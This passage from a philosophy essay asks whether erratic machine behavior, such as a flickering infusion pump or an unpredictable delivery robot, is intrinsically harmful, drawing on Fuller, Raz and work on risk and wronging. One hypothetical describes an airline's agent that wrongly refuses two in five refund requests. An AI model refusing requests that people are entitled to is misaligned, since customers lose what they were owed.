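A more practical reply is that the hospital doesn't know the expected harm. If engineers run the pump for 3,000 nights without a surge, they can be 95% confident only that the chance of one is below about 1 in 1,000 per night. At that rate, a hospital with 100 pumps would have a surge every ten nights on average. Rowe argues more generally that people usually can't find out how much objective risk they are imposing.

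A penalty for erratic behavior could therefore be a rough allowance for harms that nobody has measured. It would count them twice only if the hospital had already allowed for unseen accidents. It should also shrink as evidence accumulates, since 30,000 nights without a surge would bring the limit down to about 1 in 10,000. This is a good defense of the penalty, but it relies on the proxy claim. It gives the hospital no reason to penalize the pump with the valve once engineers have shown that the valve works and that the flicker does no other harm.

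### Planning around officials and machines

Legal philosophers have a different objection to erratic power. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Lon Fuller argued that people can't follow laws that are secret, retroactive or constantly changing, or that officials ignore in practice. He thought a government that rules this way shows indifference to people's ability to direct their own lives. Raz made a similar argument in a 1977 essay on the rule of law. We have to make plans to direct our lives, and we can't do that without foreseeing how officials will use their power over us. Erratic officials can therefore do damage even if each of their decisions is reasonable on its own.

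This argument carries over easily to a machine that does an official's job. Someone deciding whether to take a part-time job may need to know how it will affect her welfare benefits, and it makes no difference to her plans whether a clerk or a program will decide. She needs the decision to be predictable as well as consistent, because a program that always follows the same rule doesn't help her if nobody can tell her what the rule is.

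The argument is weaker for machines that have no authority over anyone. Fuller saw law as a bargain in which citizens obey and the government applies the rules it has announced. Nobody has to obey a delivery robot. People plan around it much as they plan around the weather, which is often unpredictable but wrongs nobody. But a company chose to put the robot on the sidewalk and could have chosen a more predictable one. Raz thought that upsetting people's expectations shows disrespect when a person or an institution is responsible, so pedestrians may have a complaint against the company.

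Erratic behavior that nobody notices is a harder case. Bowen discusses Stephen John's view that risk harms people by undermining their ability to make reasonable plans. Bowen follows Jonathan Herington in answering that people can enjoy the benefits of planning as long as they believe they are safe, and a risk they never hear of doesn't change that belief. The pump patients, for example, could plan the following week as confidently as anyone else.

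John's view looks more plausible when a plan depends on the machine. Suppose a traveler buys a ticket because the airline promises refunds, not knowing that its agent wrongly refuses two requests in five. She takes the flight and never asks for a refund. If she paid extra for a refundable ticket, she got less than she paid for, which is an ordinary loss. If she paid nothing extra, the refund was like the locked door that nobody tried to open. In either case, an agent that refused every request would have been worse for her, despite being consistent.

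### Unsafe, wronged or harmed

Calling something unsafe is a claim about what could happen. The pump without a valve was unsafe all night because it was a hazard in the engineers' sense. The pump with the valve had equally erratic software but was safe, so erratic behavior that carries no risk of harm isn't unsafe.

Wronging someone means failing to treat them as they have a right to expect, and it need not involve harm. Rowe describes a drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian on the sidewalk, without his ever noticing the car. He thinks it plausible that she wrongs the pedestrian, but denies that the risk harms him. The law may give that pedestrian nothing, since courts and scholars often treat harm as a general requirement of tort law, as Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, note. (This is a different Perry.)

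The intrinsic claim is easier to defend if it is about wrongs rather than harms, because people can be wronged without ending up worse off. But only someone with a duty can wrong them, and a pump has no duties. If the manufacturer or the hospital knew about the surges, it wronged the patient without a valve by exposing them to a danger they hadn't agreed to. It didn't wrong the other patient in that way. Arbitrary decisions may also wrong people who lose nothing by them, but the flickering pumps weren't deciding between anyone's claims.

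The manufacturer might still have wronged the patient with the valve if it had promised a perfectly steady flow. Placani, drawing on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, discusses a broken promise that happens to leave the other person better off. Feinberg held that even this does a kind of harm, because it sets back the person's interest in being able to settle part of their future. On this broad view, the flickering could harm that patient. But a pump that ran steadily at the wrong rate would also break a promise to deliver the right one, so the harm would come from the broken promise, whether or not the pump was erratic.

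Someone could also say that pointless flickering is bad without being bad for anyone. Rowe mentions person-affecting views in ethics, which hold that an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone, but not everyone accepts them. A person who rejects them can consistently hold that an erratic pump makes the world slightly worse, but they are then no longer claiming that the pump harmed anyone.

The claim that erratic behavior is intrinsically harmful, taken literally, can therefore hold only in unusual cases. The flickering may have harmed the patient with the valve if the patient wanted steady machines for their own sake, or if someone had promised them one. Otherwise, the flickering took nothing from the patient on any of these accounts.
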